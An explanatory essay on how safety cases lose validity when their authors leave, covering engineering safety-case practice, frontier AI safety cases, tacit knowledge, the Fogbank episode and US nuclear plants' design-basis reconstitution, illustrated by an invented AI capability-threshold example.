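# Keeping safety arguments valid when their authors leave the organization

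## What is a safety argument, and how does it stop being valid?

A safety argument is the reasoning that connects evidence to the claim that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Engineers have written such arguments for decades for reactors, railways, aircraft and other machinery that can kill people when it fails. Since 2024, researchers and companies have been working out how to write them for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A safety case is the maintained body of claims, argument, evidence and assumptions that lets other people inspect the reasoning.

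The people who build a safety argument often leave while the system is still in use. Their colleagues inherit the documents and must decide, each time something changes, whether the conclusion still follows. How well they do this depends partly on what their predecessors wrote down and partly on what has gone wrong. Safety arguments fail for several reasons, most of which have nothing to do with staffing.

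### What a safety case contains

The UK Ministry of Defence defines a safety case as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that makes "a compelling, comprehensible and valid case that a system is safe" for a specific application and environment. The definition comes from a defence standard and appears in ASEMS's *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024), the ministry's online guidance for its project teams. *A Methodology for Safety Case Development* (Bishop and Bloomfield, 1998) calls the safety case "a documented body of evidence" that provides the argument, and also limits the claim to a given use in a given setting.

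The ministry also distinguishes the safety case from the safety case report, which summarizes the arguments and evidence at a given milestone. The evidence can be stored in many places, and some of it may be outside the ministry. A newcomer who receives only the report therefore has a summary of the case as it stood at that milestone, and someone still has to find the material it references.

SCSC's *GSN Community Standard* (2021), which sets the rules for a diagram language that safety engineers use to draw arguments, defines an argument as a connected series of claims that together establish an overall claim. In a safety case, narrower claims support each broader one, and evidence such as a test result or a calculation should support the narrowest.

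Two further parts of a safety argument, context and assumptions, matter a great deal once the authors have gone. Context is the information a reader needs to interpret a claim, such as the system it covers, the operating limits and the list of hazards. An assumption is something the authors take as true without proving it, whether or not they write it down. In one of the standard's examples, an engineer argues that a system is safe because the design eliminates every hazard. The team's list of identified hazards is context because it defines "every hazard". The claim that the list is complete is an assumption. If someone later finds a hazard missing from the list, the argument no longer holds, even though every test result in the file is still correct.

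The standard describes an assumption as an "intentionally unsubstantiated statement", but practice has often fallen short of this. In *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Maintenance*, Kelly and McDermid drew on published work and discussions with safety engineers at Rolls-Royce. They reported that in many existing safety cases context was "assumed knowledge" and assumptions were implicit, so working out what a change affected took "a significant amount of detective work".

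Even explicit assumptions need attention after approval. Bishop and Bloomfield noted that a safety case quite often includes assumptions about how components will behave that are plausible but unverified when the system is accepted. They recommended monitoring these assumptions in operation and gathering field evidence for them, which requires somebody to know which assumptions they are.

Logicians call an argument valid when its conclusion follows from its premises, whether or not the premises are true. Safety engineers also require the premises to be true. Kelly and McDermid wanted a "living argument that always correctly portrays the safety of a system". By that standard, a safety case with one outdated premise is no longer valid, even if its logic is faultless.

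### From nuclear plants to AI models

Britain formally introduced safety cases for its nuclear industry in 1965, according to Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*. In energy, petrochemicals and transport, developers had traditionally shown that a system was safe by showing that it followed specific design rules. According to Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s led people to doubt that following rules made developers think hard enough about their own systems. Safety cases required developers to explain why their systems were safe. Buhl and colleagues concede that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, although most practitioners consider them effective.

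The idea reached frontier AI in 2024. In March, *Safety Cases*, by Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, proposed four kinds of argument a developer might make. The simplest is inability, meaning that the model could not cause a catastrophe even if it tried. The others are that control measures would stop it, that it is trustworthy despite being capable of harm, and, for much more powerful systems, that credible AI advisers vouch for it. In October, Buhl and colleagues proposed that a frontier AI safety case should contain objectives, arguments, evidence and scope. Their "scope" includes the assumptions and is close to what Kelly and McDermid call context. The UK's AI Security Institute made safety cases a research programme the same year, and both Anthropic and Google DeepMind have written them into their safety frameworks.

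Feakins and colleagues think this new literature uses the term "safety case" but omits much of the method. In older industries, the safety case starts with the design and continues until the system is scrapped. They argue that much of the AI work treats it only as a justification for the decision to release. This criticism is slightly unfair to Buhl and colleagues, who call the safety case "a living document" and ask developers to keep updating it after release, but it fits work that concentrates on a fixed deployment window. The criticism also matters for staff turnover, because if a company writes its argument only to get through a release decision, nobody has the job of keeping the argument true afterwards.

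### An invented example

A hypothetical company tests its AI model on a dangerous skill, such as breaking into computer networks, and treats the model as safe to release if it scores below 40%. The model scores 22%, so the company releases it.

The person who wrote the safety argument believes that danger starts at a score of 50%. She also expects users to build tools around the model that will make it better at the task, so she allows a margin of 10 points and sets the limit at 40%. A model that only just passes should then stay below 50% even with the new tools. She leaves the organization without writing down this reasoning.

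When new tools appear, her successor repeats the test with them attached. The model scores 37%, which is below the 40% limit, so the successor records a pass.

But the tools added 15 points, not 10. Another gain of that size would take the model from 37% to 52%, past the 50% at which the author thought danger began. If the successor had known where the limit came from, they could have lowered it to 35% (50 − 15) in a minute, and the model's 37% would have failed. The next gain may not be as large, but this one shows that the 10-point allowance was too small, and the successor doesn't know the limit includes an allowance.

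Here, the claim is that the model is safe to release, and the evidence is the test score. The context includes the model version, the test, and the fact that users can attach tools. The reasoning is an inability argument: a model this weak at the task cannot do serious harm with it. The author recorded all of this but never wrote down the two assumptions, that danger starts at 50% and that tools add no more than 10 points.

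At 37% the model is still below 50%, so the claim that it is safe today may well be true even though the argument for it has failed. Bishop and Bloomfield suggested giving important claims two or more independent arguments, so that if one fails another can still support the claim, but the invented company has only one.

### Four ways to fail

The most common worry in the engineering literature is that the system, or the way people use it, changes. Kelly and McDermid mention Britain's Magnox nuclear reactors, where the wish to run plants for longer than planned challenged assumptions about their lifetime. Their best example is a buzzer in a train cab that warns the driver of danger. The safety argument relies on the assumption, perhaps unstated, that drivers will take notice. If the buzzer sounds more often than it needs to, drivers learn to cancel it by instinct and carry on, which makes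 the argument false even though the equipment still works as designed.

AI models change faster than trains. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) points out that aircraft software stays frozen after certification, whereas developers keep changing AI systems through fine-tuning, retraining and access to new tools. Developers also find out what a model can do only after they have trained it. Reviewers raised a further problem with inability arguments in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026). Google DeepMind had argued that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model lacked the abilities it would need to cause severe harm while secretly pursuing its own aims. One of those abilities is situational awareness, roughly a model's grasp of its own circumstances. This ability also makes a product more useful, so the developer is working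 to remove the weakness on which its safety argument depends. DeepMind limited the argument to immediate successors of the model within four months, but the reviewers objected that this limit was not tied to anything measurable. They wrote that even a well-constructed safety case "degrades silently" without some way of maintaining it.

An argument can also fail when new evidence contradicts it, even if the system has not changed. For example, operating records may show that a part fails more often than the safety case estimated. Under ASEMS, if evidence undermines an argument that reviewers had accepted, the project should question the whole safety case and reassess the system, and may have to take it out of service.

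Other arguments were wrong from the start. Haddon-Cave (2017), the British judge who led the official review into the loss of a Nimrod military aircraft, said that the aircraft was declared safe in its safety case "when manifestly it was not". Better record-keeping would preserve such an argument along with its mistakes.

Finally, an argument may still hold when nobody left in the organization can defend or revise it. The system is as safe as it was, but the organization can no longer explain why or tell which changes would be safe to make.

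The invented company could run into any of these problems, and for each one it helps to ask what would have been different if the author had still worked there.

| How the argument fails | What happens at the invented company | If the author had stayed |
|---|---|---|
| The system or its use changes | New tools add 15 points; the allowance was 10 | It fails anyway, but she can see that 37% is too high |
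| New evidence contradicts it | Researchers show that models become dangerous at 42% | It fails anyway, but she knows that the limit depends on the danger point |
| It was wrong from the start | The test leaves out a task at which the model excels, so 22% was always too low | It fails anyway, and she may be the last to notice |
| It holds, but nobody can defend or revise it | Tools add 6 points and the score reaches 28%; a regulator asks why the limit is 40%, and nobody knows | She answers the question |

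### What a departure changes

In three of the four rows, the argument fails whether or not the author stays. Her resignation removes the person most likely to notice that an assumption has become false, but it does not change the model, the tools or the point at which danger begins. The effect of losing her can go unnoticed for as long as nothing else changes.

Writers on safety cases do not always distinguish between a case becoming false and it becoming harder to tell that it is false. *Maintenance of the Safety Case* says that a case nobody uses will stay valid for "perhaps a year or so". By then critical staff will have turned over, new products or procedures will have arrived, people will be using the equipment differently, or an unforeseen accident may have happened. These are all sensible reasons to worry, but turnover differs from the rest because it makes it harder to find out when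 a change, such as a new procedure, has made the case false.

According to the same text, outdated safety information is worse than none, because people with no analysis assume that things are risky, while people with an old one assume that nothing has changed. The successor at the invented company is an example. A jump from 22% to 37% would probably have alarmed somebody if there had been no limit, but it passed because it was below the 40% limit.

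One reason the Ministry of Defence's ASEMS guidance gives for having safety cases is that written records of safety decisions offset the ministry's high staff turnover and the weak corporate memory of large organizations. Its nine examples of changes that should prompt a revision include new activities, a new operating environment and the contracting out of safety work, but not the departure of the people who wrote the case. The guidance also says more generally that changes in "organisation" can call for a review if they could appreciably alter risk. A project team could reasonably take this to cover the loss of a key author, but could just as reasonably miss it.

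An author's departure can occasionally help when the safety argument was wrong from the start. The author is badly placed to see the mistake, and a successor who has to work through the reasoning afresh may find it, but only if enough of the reasoning was written down.

The invented author could have written down more with little effort. The sample safety case that Buhl and colleagues sketched in 2024 includes, among its assumptions, a stated allowance for one year of expected gains from better prompting and from scaffolding, the software that people build around a model. Once the model's gains exceed the allowance, the developer must prepare a new safety case. From a note like that, the successor would have learned that 15 points was too many, but not how the author arrived at 10, what she had seen earlier tools do, or how sure she was of the 50%. Some of that may have been tacit knowledge,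 which people use but have not written down and may not be able to write down fully.

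## What knowledge leaves with an author?

Michael Polanyi, a physical chemist who turned to philosophy, introduced the idea of tacit knowledge. Polanyi (1962) wrote in *Tacit Knowing*, "There are things that we know but cannot tell." He knew how to ride a bicycle and swim, but could not tell anyone how he kept his balance or stayed afloat.

Polanyi's explanation was that people can describe whatever they are attending to, but are unsure about, or entirely ignorant of, the things they rely on while attending to something else. An engineer reading a test report attends to the result. She also relies on the misleading tests she has seen before, and may struggle to answer if a colleague asks why this one looks wrong.

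Asking authors to write more down can preserve some of their tacit knowledge, but not all of it. In *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge*, Collins (2010) divides tacit knowledge into three kinds. Relational tacit knowledge is what people could describe if somebody put in the effort. Somatic tacit knowledge is what people can do with their bodies but can't explain, such as balancing on a bike. Collective tacit knowledge, such as the rules of a language, belongs to a society. According to the website Commoncog's summary of Collins, relational knowledge stays unwritten because people don't know how to put it into words or don't want to.

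The author at the invented company knew at least five kinds of things that her successor would need. They are described below, with a few details added to the example.

| What the author knows | At the invented company | Could she have written it down? |
|---|---|---|
| Unstated assumptions | Danger starts at 50%; tools add at most 10 points | Yes, in two lines |
| Rejected alternatives | She tried a harder test and dropped it because its scores varied too much between runs | Yes, if she thought anyone would care |
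| Known weak points | The test has very few tasks of one important type | Yes, but she may not have wanted to |
| How far to trust the evidence | She has seen scores like this move when someone rewords the instructions | Partly |
| Whom to ask | A colleague in another team built the test | Yes, but the answer goes out of date |

Most of the knowledge that leaves with an author is relational. Rejected alternatives are easy to undervalue because the safety case works without them, but a successor who doesn't know that a harder test was rejected may switch to it and not notice the problem. An author may also prefer not to write down the argument's weak points, because a written admission can end up in front of a regulator or a court.

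Somatic knowledge hardly matters to the argument, though it can matter to the evidence if a technician's skill produced it. Collective knowledge matters more, because specialists share a sense of what counts as a decent test. A successor from the same field has that sense without noticing it, but a successor from another field lacks it, and the file will look complete to both of them.

### Details that nobody thought to mention

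The sociologist Collins began by studying the TEA laser, a powerful new kind of gas laser that a Canadian defence laboratory announced in early 1970. For *The TEA Set* (Collins, 1974), he found seven British laboratories that had built or were building one in 1971 and interviewed their staff. He later interviewed staff at five North American laboratories from which the technique had spread. The laser suited him partly because it was easy to tell whether one worked.

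In "The TEA Set" (1974), Harry Collins reports that nobody he spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, even with unpublished reports, although several had tried. The laboratories that succeeded had visited or telephoned one with a working laser, or had hired someone from one. But a person who had already built a simpler version of the laser could make another in a few days.

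Some of this was ordinary academic rivalry. A member of the Canadian laboratory told Collins that a published article gives "never enough to enable anyone else to do it". But people with nothing to hide also left out things that mattered. In Physics Today's *Q&A*, Collins gave the example of a laser's circuit diagram, which is correct but doesn't show how long the wire to the top electrode should be. Someone working only from the diagram naturally puts the big, heavy capacitor on the bench, which makes that wire too long for the laser to work. Anyone who had visited another laboratory would have built a metal frame to hold the capacitor close to the electrode.

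The opposite mistake also happened when one laboratory supplied equations for the shape of its electrodes and gave the impression that the machining had to be very precise. A second laboratory found the job impossible. But a third filed the shapes roughly from templates, a fourth used aluminium banister rail, and both of their lasers worked. The limits in a safety case can mislead in the same way, because a figure of 40% looks the same whether it marks a hard boundary or includes a generous allowance.

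Better writing helps only up to a point. Collins mentions one unusually thorough article with scale drawings, photographs and manufacturers' part numbers. When an American laboratory set out to follow it, its staff first telephoned the authors to check that the tolerances were correct. After the call they decided to make the electrodes from graphite instead of aluminium. An author could have written that down too, but would have had to guess which of many details a stranger would get wrong, whereas a stranger on the telephone can ask.

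Knowing whom to ask does not always lead people to ask. Eight of the fifteen possible pairs of British laboratories, excluding one well-connected government laboratory, did not know of each other's work on the laser. Collins's interviews gave them the names, but none of them got in touch. A list of contacts in a safety case may also go unused unless somebody has a reason to call and the contact has a reason to answer.

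Russian scientists measured the quality factor of sapphire, roughly how long a crystal keeps ringing after a tap, about 20 years before anyone in the West managed to repeat the measurement in 1999. Collins (2001), in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire*, attributes at least some of that delay to tacit knowledge that had not reached the West.

### How far to trust the evidence

A longer article could have included most of the missing laser details. Judgement about evidence is harder to write down, and the best study of it concerns nuclear weapons. In *Knowing Machines*, MacKenzie reports research with Graham Spinardi, first published in 1995, on whether the world could "uninvent" these weapons if designers stopped work for long enough. They interviewed nearly fifty current and retired weapons laboratory staff about unclassified matters.

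The designers relied on computer programs of 100,000 to a million lines to predict how a weapon would explode. They knew these programs were approximations. They called a prediction "pretty good" if the measured explosion came within 25% of it, and sometimes a program gave the right answer without anyone knowing why. One designer explained that several models might fit the same test result, and that a model could be fine in some circumstances and completely wrong in others, without the designers knowing which were which.

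The rest was judgement, a feel for what would work and which parts of the programs to trust. One designer tried to put it all into a classified textbook but failed because, he said, "It's too dynamic." New designers learned from senior ones and took about five years to become useful. Designers also needed this judgement to assess small defects. In the late 1980s, staff at Livermore, one of the two American design laboratories, handled 150 to 200 requests a month for each weapon system to determine whether a nick or scratch on a component mattered.

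Whoever inherits a safety argument does similar work whenever something changes. Records of earlier decisions help, but the next scratch is always slightly different.

MacKenzie and Spinardi warn readers to take this testimony with "a pinch of salt". Some of it was part of a campaign against a ban on nuclear testing, and some may have been an elite group justifying its own existence. The designers also worked on sophisticated weapons that were close to the point of failure. Everyone agreed that judgement was essential for these weapons, but the need was more disputable for cruder ones. If the same holds for safety arguments, a successor needs less judgement to maintain the argument for a model that scores 22% against a limit of 40% than for one that scores 37%.

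### When the documents exist and readers still miss the point

The Danish computer scientist Peter Naur went further than Collins or MacKenzie. In *Programming as Theory Building* (1985), he argues that programmers mainly produce their own understanding of how a program deals with some part of the world, and that the program and its documentation are secondary. He calls this understanding a theory, borrowing the word from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle. A person who has a theory can do the work and also explain it, defend it and answer questions about it.

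According to Naur, programmers who have the theory of a program can do three things that documents cannot do for them: explain how each part relates to the world, justify why it is as it is, and respond well when someone wants the program changed. Changing a program well means seeing how a new demand resembles something the program already does. Naur thought that rules could not capture such resemblances, any more than they can capture the likeness between two faces.

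His main example is a compiler, a program that translates code into a form a computer can run. One group wrote it, and a second group wanted to extend it to a slightly larger language. The second group had the full annotated code, extensive written discussion of the design, and access to the first group for advice. Yet in several major cases it proposed additions that ignored facilities already in the compiler, which the documentation discussed at length, and that would have destroyed the design's simplicity. The first group spotted the problem instantly and suggested simple solutions within the existing structure.

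Other programmers later took over the extended compiler without the authors' help. About ten years on, one of the original group learned that the structure was still visible but that shapeless additions had made it useless.

This case shows the limits of documentation more clearly than the lasers do, because capable, motivated readers had the information in front of them and did not see that it applied. Something similar could happen to a safety case through a series of revisions that each look reasonable, made by people who have read every page.

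Still, Naur's evidence is thin. He describes two cases, from his own experience or from people directly involved, and has no comparison cases. Studies measuring how developer turnover affects software came later. His conclusion also goes further than the compiler story supports. The second group missed what the documents covered, but that doesn't show that no document could have helped. Naur doesn't say whether the documentation explained which kinds of extension each facility was meant for. A note reading "if you add a feature of this type, put it here" might have prevented some of the trouble.

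The obvious objection to Naur is that much of what departing authors take with them could have been written down, as the two missing assumptions at the invented company could. Naur's "theory" groups easily recorded facts like these with skills that take years to learn, and Collins's categories are useful because they separate the two. The objection is much weaker for the weapons designers' judgement. It also concerns what an author should have done before leaving. Once she has gone and nobody can reach her, a fact she could have written down in a minute may be as hard to recover as a skill.

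### Getting the knowledge back

Naur says a program dies when the team that holds its theory breaks up. A dead program can keep running and producing useful results, and its death shows only when people request changes and nobody can respond intelligently. He calls it "strictly impossible" to revive the theory from documents alone, but also says that revival is costly at best and may produce a different theory. These statements are consistent if he means that a new team can't recover the original theory but can build its own. Naur would prefer that the new team discard the old program and solve the problem afresh.

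The history of the atomic bomb supports this milder version. In 1945 Soviet scientists received a detailed diagram and description of the American plutonium bomb from the spy Klaus Fuchs, and decided to copy it. They took four years, slightly longer than the original project, and their leader said they had to repeat all the calculations and experiments. Britain took five years, even though more than twenty members of its wartime mission had worked at the American laboratory. MacKenzie and Spinardi see both efforts as closer to reinvention than to copying.

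But Britain and the Soviet Union both built a bomb, and the Soviet team did so without anyone who had worked on the American one. The time they took is also not a reliable measure of missing knowledge, because the Soviet Union had to create an entire atomic industry, and Britain was short of skilled staff and of resources to make nuclear material.

A later American case involved Fogbank, a classified material in the W76, a warhead carried by submarines. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which looks after American nuclear weapons, needed more Fogbank from 2000 onwards to refurbish old warheads. *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), a report by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that NNSA had kept few records of how it made the material in the 1980s. Almost all the expert staff had retired or left, and only a small pilot facility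 remained of the production plant.

NNSA knew all this and planned to open a new plant early enough to allow two years of practice, experiment at the pilot facility in the meantime, and develop a substitute material. The plant opened about a year late, which halved the practice time. NNSA moved money away from the pilot facility for a while, even though work there showed that certain techniques made a large difference to quality. It also set the substitute aside until 2007, partly because it was confident it could make Fogbank again. NNSA's review of an earlier warhead programme had found that the assumption "we did it before so we can do it again" was often wrong.

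The first refurbished warhead was a year late, and NNSA spent $69 million on the problem: $22 million to fix Fogbank production, $23 million on the substitute, and $24 million to keep the assembly plant ready during the delay.

GAO lists lost expertise among the reasons remaking Fogbank was risky, but blames the delay and extra cost on NNSA's failure to carry out its own plan. In a response reproduced in the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK* (2009), NNSA denied having lost the recipe but conceded that retirements and departures had complicated the work. It also said the new Fogbank was at least as good as the old. In the same year, Los Alamos, the other American design laboratory, published an article titled "Fogbank: Lost Knowledge Regained". Nuclear Watch New Mexico's *Curating the Stockpile* cites that article as proof that the job had needed only some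 emphasis, and objects that others had used the loss of Fogbank to argue for new warheads.

The records, the staff and the plant had all gone, so nobody can isolate the effect of the staff leaving. The case does show that a new team can recover lost knowledge when it has money, time and something to experiment on.

Mistakes are harder to notice when people try this with safety arguments. Builders can see they have missed something when their laser doesn't work, and NNSA could check new Fogbank against its design requirements. The successor at the invented company had no such warning, because the misunderstanding produced a pass. New staff can rerun a test, but they won't learn from it why the author thought danger began at 50%.

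### What to write down and what to hand over in person

A document can record the assumptions, the origin of each limit, the options the author rejected and why, the weak points, and the names of people who know more. It can also record a judgement that the author cannot fully explain. Suppose she had written that 50% was her own estimate, based on two earlier models, and that 42% would not surprise her. Her successor still could not have produced the estimate, but would have known how little to rely on it.

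Contact with the author lets a successor ask questions the author did not foresee and practice making judgments. In Naur's compiler case, the authors were most useful when they reviewed what the newcomers proposed to do. Naur thought newcomers learned a program's theory chiefly by doing the relevant work under supervision, much as people learn to write or to play an instrument. In a handover, the successor could propose responses to invented changes, such as new tools that push the score to 37%, and the author could say what is wrong with them. Naur's view suggests this would work better than having the author walk her successor through the file. In the 37% case, she would have objected to the response at once, and the two missing assumptions would have come out in the conversation.

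Some judgement takes much longer to pass on. After the United States stopped testing nuclear weapons, its laboratories trained a new generation of scientists with supercomputers and with underground experiments that stopped short of a nuclear explosion. Even so, the Institute for Advanced Study's *How Do You Know a Nuclear Weapon Works* quotes senior managers as saying that confidence in the weapons rests in the end on expert judgement. An author with a few weeks' notice can write down her assumptions and talk through some likely changes, but that is far too little time to pass on the kind of judgement that took weapons designers five years to learn. Whoever will inherit that judgement needs to work alongside her well before she resigns.

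## What happened when nuclear plants lost the reasons behind their designs?

A nuclear plant can run for sixty years or more, so most of the people who designed it will retire before it closes. Its owner keeps replacing pumps, adding electrical equipment and rewriting procedures. Before each change, an engineer needs to know what the original designers relied on. In the 1980s, American inspectors found that engineers at several plants could not easily find this information.

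Nuclear engineers call this knowledge the design basis. It covers the conditions a plant must withstand and the reasons, limits and calculations behind its design. For a backup battery, it includes the equipment the battery must power in an emergency, for how long, and the calculation showing that it can.

American regulations define the term more narrowly, as the functions each part of a plant must perform and the values that bound its design. Imbro (1991) reported in *An Assessment of Design Control Practices and Design Reconstitution Programs* that some electricity companies (utilities) concluded from this that they needed only those functions and values, not the analysis behind them. Such a utility was in much the same position as the successor at the invented company, who had the 40% limit but not the reasons for it.

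Imbro worked for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which surveyed six utilities and one reactor vendor in 1989. The survey team spent two or three days at each, interviewing engineers and looking at samples of their documents and plant changes. The team wrote that it was very difficult to judge the industry's performance from so few short visits.

### Who had the documents

For a typical American plant, one vendor supplied the reactor and its cooling system, an engineering firm designed most of the rest, and other companies made the equipment. According to Imbro, most utilities with early plants saw no need to obtain these companies' design files when the plants received their licences, or to keep the files up to date afterwards.

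Vendors generally did not update their design documents after handing over a plant unless a utility paid them to. They also kept some material to themselves. For example, utilities bought the assumptions and results of accident analyses but did not receive the methods or computer programs.

The vendor in the survey worried that many utilities had misunderstood the handover documents. These mostly described what the vendor had built, so that it could supply a matching replacement for any part, and did not necessarily explain why it had built the plant that way.

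Some reasons had never been on file at the plant, because designers often adapted the designs of earlier plants. They might size a tank by scaling up an earlier plant's tank in proportion to the new reactor's power, so the original calculation was for the earlier plant.

Utilities that tried to recover their documents searched vendors' archives, local warehouses and engineers' personal files. They might screen over a million documents for one plant. Some of what they found was in letters, meeting minutes and notes of telephone conferences. One utility's original engineering firm had closed its local office and later become part of another company.

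### What the inspectors found

In 1985 the NRC began inspections that examined the design of particular safety systems in detail. Imbro describes findings from four plants. At one, Pilgrim in Massachusetts, information about an emergency cooling system was spread across so many documents that the operators' training materials contained numerous errors.

The Turkey Point nuclear plant in Florida relied on an untested assumption about how long its backup nitrogen would last. If a reactor there loses its normal water supply, an auxiliary system feeds water to the steam generators, which carry heat away from the reactor. The valves that controlled this flow ran on compressed air, with nitrogen as a backup. The plant's procedures and training assumed that operators would have 15 to 20 minutes to bring in more nitrogen before it ran out, but a test after the inspection showed that it lasted 6 to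 7 minutes. The plant had also halved the pressure at which an alarm warned of low nitrogen, without an adequate safety evaluation, so the warning would come later.

It isn't clear that anyone's departure caused this. The figure of 15 to 20 minutes was in daily use, and whoever first worked it out may have been wrong.

Fort Calhoun in Nebraska had a 60-cell battery for its safety equipment. The utility disconnected two cells to reduce the voltage during charging. It justified using 58 cells with a 1979 estimate of the battery's load, which nobody had updated for equipment added since. The inspectors cited this as a failure to ensure that changes did not use up the original design margins. Imbro does not report that 58 cells were too few. The battery may have had plenty of capacity left, but the utility had no up-to-date calculation to show it.

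Fort Calhoun's engineers had also come to rely heavily on the plant's safety analysis report, because nobody had kept the original calculations in a usable form. The report was a licensing document that did not contain everything someone would need to change the plant, and it could be 18 months out of date.

The case at Arkansas Nuclear One comes closest to a forgotten reason. The NRC had approved a design with check valves, which let steam flow in only one direction. Without them, a broken steam pipe and the failure of one power supply could together empty both steam generators and cut off their emergency water. The utility dropped the valves because of operational concerns and did not consider the effect on safety. As with Naur's compiler, the reason for the valves had been written down, since the NRC had approved the design on the understanding that they would prevent this accident.

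Margins could also disappear without any single bad decision. Many plants opened with spare capacity in their emergency electrical systems, and designers kept adding equipment because they were confident that plenty was left. Utilities then discovered that their emergency diesel generators would have to run above the manufacturer's rating for continuous use. None of the six utilities surveyed had thoroughly tracked its margins or the combined effect of small changes. The invented company has the same weakness, because nobody is tracking how much of the 10-point allowance each new tool uses.

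*Design Basis Reconstitution for Long Term Operation of Nuclear Power Plants*, a 2023 guide from the International Atomic Energy Agency, includes a case in which a test caught the mistake. Engineers at an unnamed plant replaced the control panels for emergency cooling equipment. The new panels matched the old ones in form, fit and function, but nobody had specified how quickly they had to switch to emergency power. The old panels switched in 100 milliseconds, but the new ones took more than 140 and failed their start-up test, which still included the correct requirement.

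### How much did the loss of designers matter?

The reasoning behind a design is probably the hardest part to recover. Imbro argued this in *Reconstitution of Design Bases and Design Documents* (1989), explaining that companies' memories of why they had made particular decisions had faded. An engineer who doesn't see why a component is in a certain place may defeat its purpose by moving it.

The 1989 survey team similarly concluded that what a company remembers about a design "fades over the years as a result of staff turnover and attrition", as Imbro put it, and that rebuilding the design basis becomes harder the longer a utility waits. The vendor agreed. It had only a limited number of senior people who could still help with any given system, and it urged utilities to start rebuilding while the engineers who had worked on the original designs were available. If the vendor could not find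 a written reason, it could ask those engineers, then record and file the answer they agreed on, but only until they left.

The team also noticed that utilities with recently opened plants had larger design staffs and did more of the basic engineering themselves. Utilities whose plants dated from the early to mid-1970s tended to have smaller staffs, who managed contractors and did not always know enough to ask them the right questions. Utilities that kept a solid engineering staff tended to understand their designs better.

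These are plausible judgements by experienced people, but the survey did not measure turnover, and Imbro does not trace any of the four plants' problems to someone's departure. The team listed the loss of experienced staff as one of six things a utility should consider when deciding whether to rebuild its design basis. The others included heavy reliance on contractors, missing calculations, and the usual shift of money and attention from design to operation once a plant opens. An older plant is likely to have several of these problems at once, and the survey provides no way to separate them.

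### Counting the problems

For several years the NRC left the repair work mostly to the industry. In 1992 it issued a policy statement urging utilities to check their design information, and in 1993 it drafted a letter asking them to describe their plans. All but one of the commenters called the letter unnecessary, and the NRC dropped it. It also cut back on large design inspections, partly because they burdened utilities.

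Design problems that emerged in 1995 at the Millstone plant in Connecticut and at other plants raised doubts about whether utilities could keep their plants within the design basis. The NRC's *Request for Information Pursuant to 10 CFR 50.54(f)* (1996), a letter to plant owners, gave them 120 days to explain under oath why they believed their plants still matched that basis. The NRC now believed that the industry's voluntary efforts had "not been effective in all cases".

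The NRC's *Causes and Significance of Design-Basis Issues at U.S. Nuclear Power Plants* (2000) has the best count of these problems. Plants must tell the NRC when they find that they are outside their design basis or in a condition that nobody has analysed. The study found over 3,100 such reports from 1985 to 1997, or about 240 a year, though the yearly number varied widely.

| Year | Reports with design-basis issues | What the NRC was doing |
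|---|---|---|
| 1985–1987 | 155 to 184 a year | Starting its detailed inspections, which became widespread from 1987 |
| 1988 and 1989 | 254 and 251 | Inspecting widely |
| 1995 | 194 | Doing fewer large design inspections |
| 1996 | 377 | Sending out inspection teams again and demanding information from utilities |
| 1997 | 563 | Continuing both |

The counts rose when the NRC looked harder. From 1995 to 1997 they also appeared to correlate with the effort it put into engineering inspections. The count almost tripled over that period, but American utilities probably didn't lose knowledge of their designs almost three times as fast in 1997 as in 1995. Inspection effort affects the lower figure too, so it doesn't show that the plants were in good order in 1995.

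About 70% of the 1997 issues involved design errors that dated from the plant's original licensing. Procedures contributed to 28%, human error to 23% and later modifications to 14%, with many reports citing more than one cause. Keeping the original designers on would not have prevented the errors that dated from licensing, because those errors were already there while the designers were still at work, although one of them might have found an error sooner.

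In 1997, plants licensed before 1975 reported an average of 6.1 issues each, against 3.6 for plants licensed after 1984. Lost design knowledge may not explain the whole difference. Older plants had had more time to lose their designers, but many had also been designed before the NRC's rules on quality assurance and record-keeping, and utilities had had longer to modify them. A few troubled plants can also raise an average. Six of the 110 plants accounted for 28% of the year's issues, including 37 at Crystal River 3 in Florida and 26 at Millstone 3.

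NRC staff classed only a small fraction of the 563 issues as potentially significant. They set aside 114 that concerned earthquakes or fire because their methods for estimating those risks were too uncertain. From 1990 to 1997, the share of reports that counted as possible precursors to a serious accident fell steadily while the number of issues grew. That is roughly what one would expect if inspectors and utilities were searching harder and finding smaller problems.

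The figures show that hundreds of mistakes could survive in approved designs for decades. They are weak evidence about staff turnover, which the study did not measure. A utility reporting a faulty calculation had no particular reason to mention whether the person who made it had retired.

### How to rebuild a design basis

When a plant has lost the reasons behind its design, engineers call the work of recovering them design basis reconstitution. According to the IAEA, the usual cause of the loss is poor configuration control, the process that keeps a plant, its documents and its procedures consistent. The IAEA tells utilities to fix that process too, or they will have to rebuild the design basis again.

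A utility first decides how much design information to rebuild. The IAEA sets out five levels of effort. The lightest work, re-administration, corrects or completes only the information needed for one specific problem. Restoration reviews and checks all the design information, either for selected systems or, at level 4, for every system. At level 5, recreation, the utility has almost nothing to start from. The IAEA recommends choosing systems by their importance to safety and by how much trouble they cause in daily operation.

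Next, the utility freezes the set of documents under review. The plant will keep changing during the project, so reviewers who always used the latest versions would never finish. They pick a date and record which version of each document applied then. If they later need another document, they add the version that applied on the same date. At the end, they check whether any change made since that date affects the results.

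Before reading the files, reviewers should list what the files ought to contain. They start with the accidents the plant must survive, work out what each system has to do in them, and then list the calculations needed to show that it can. Only one of the utilities that Imbro and the survey team visited had done this systematically. Many of the others could not be sure which calculations were missing, because they had never defined which ones they needed. Someone checking a safety argument has the same difficulty, because nothing in the text shows that an assumption was left out.

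The IAEA then divides the work between a discovery team, which looks for problems, and a response team, which deals with them. It separates the two because engineers like solving problems, especially ones they have found themselves, and past projects ran late because reviewers stopped to fix things. The discovery team has three groups, which look at what the utility promised the regulator, whether the design can do it, and whether operators' procedures reflect it. To save time, they can trace a few critical requirements from the licence to the procedures. The IAEA suggests mixing outsiders, who are less attached to the plant's habits, with staff who know its history. The response team should consist mainly of plant staff, partly so that they come to regard the results as their own.

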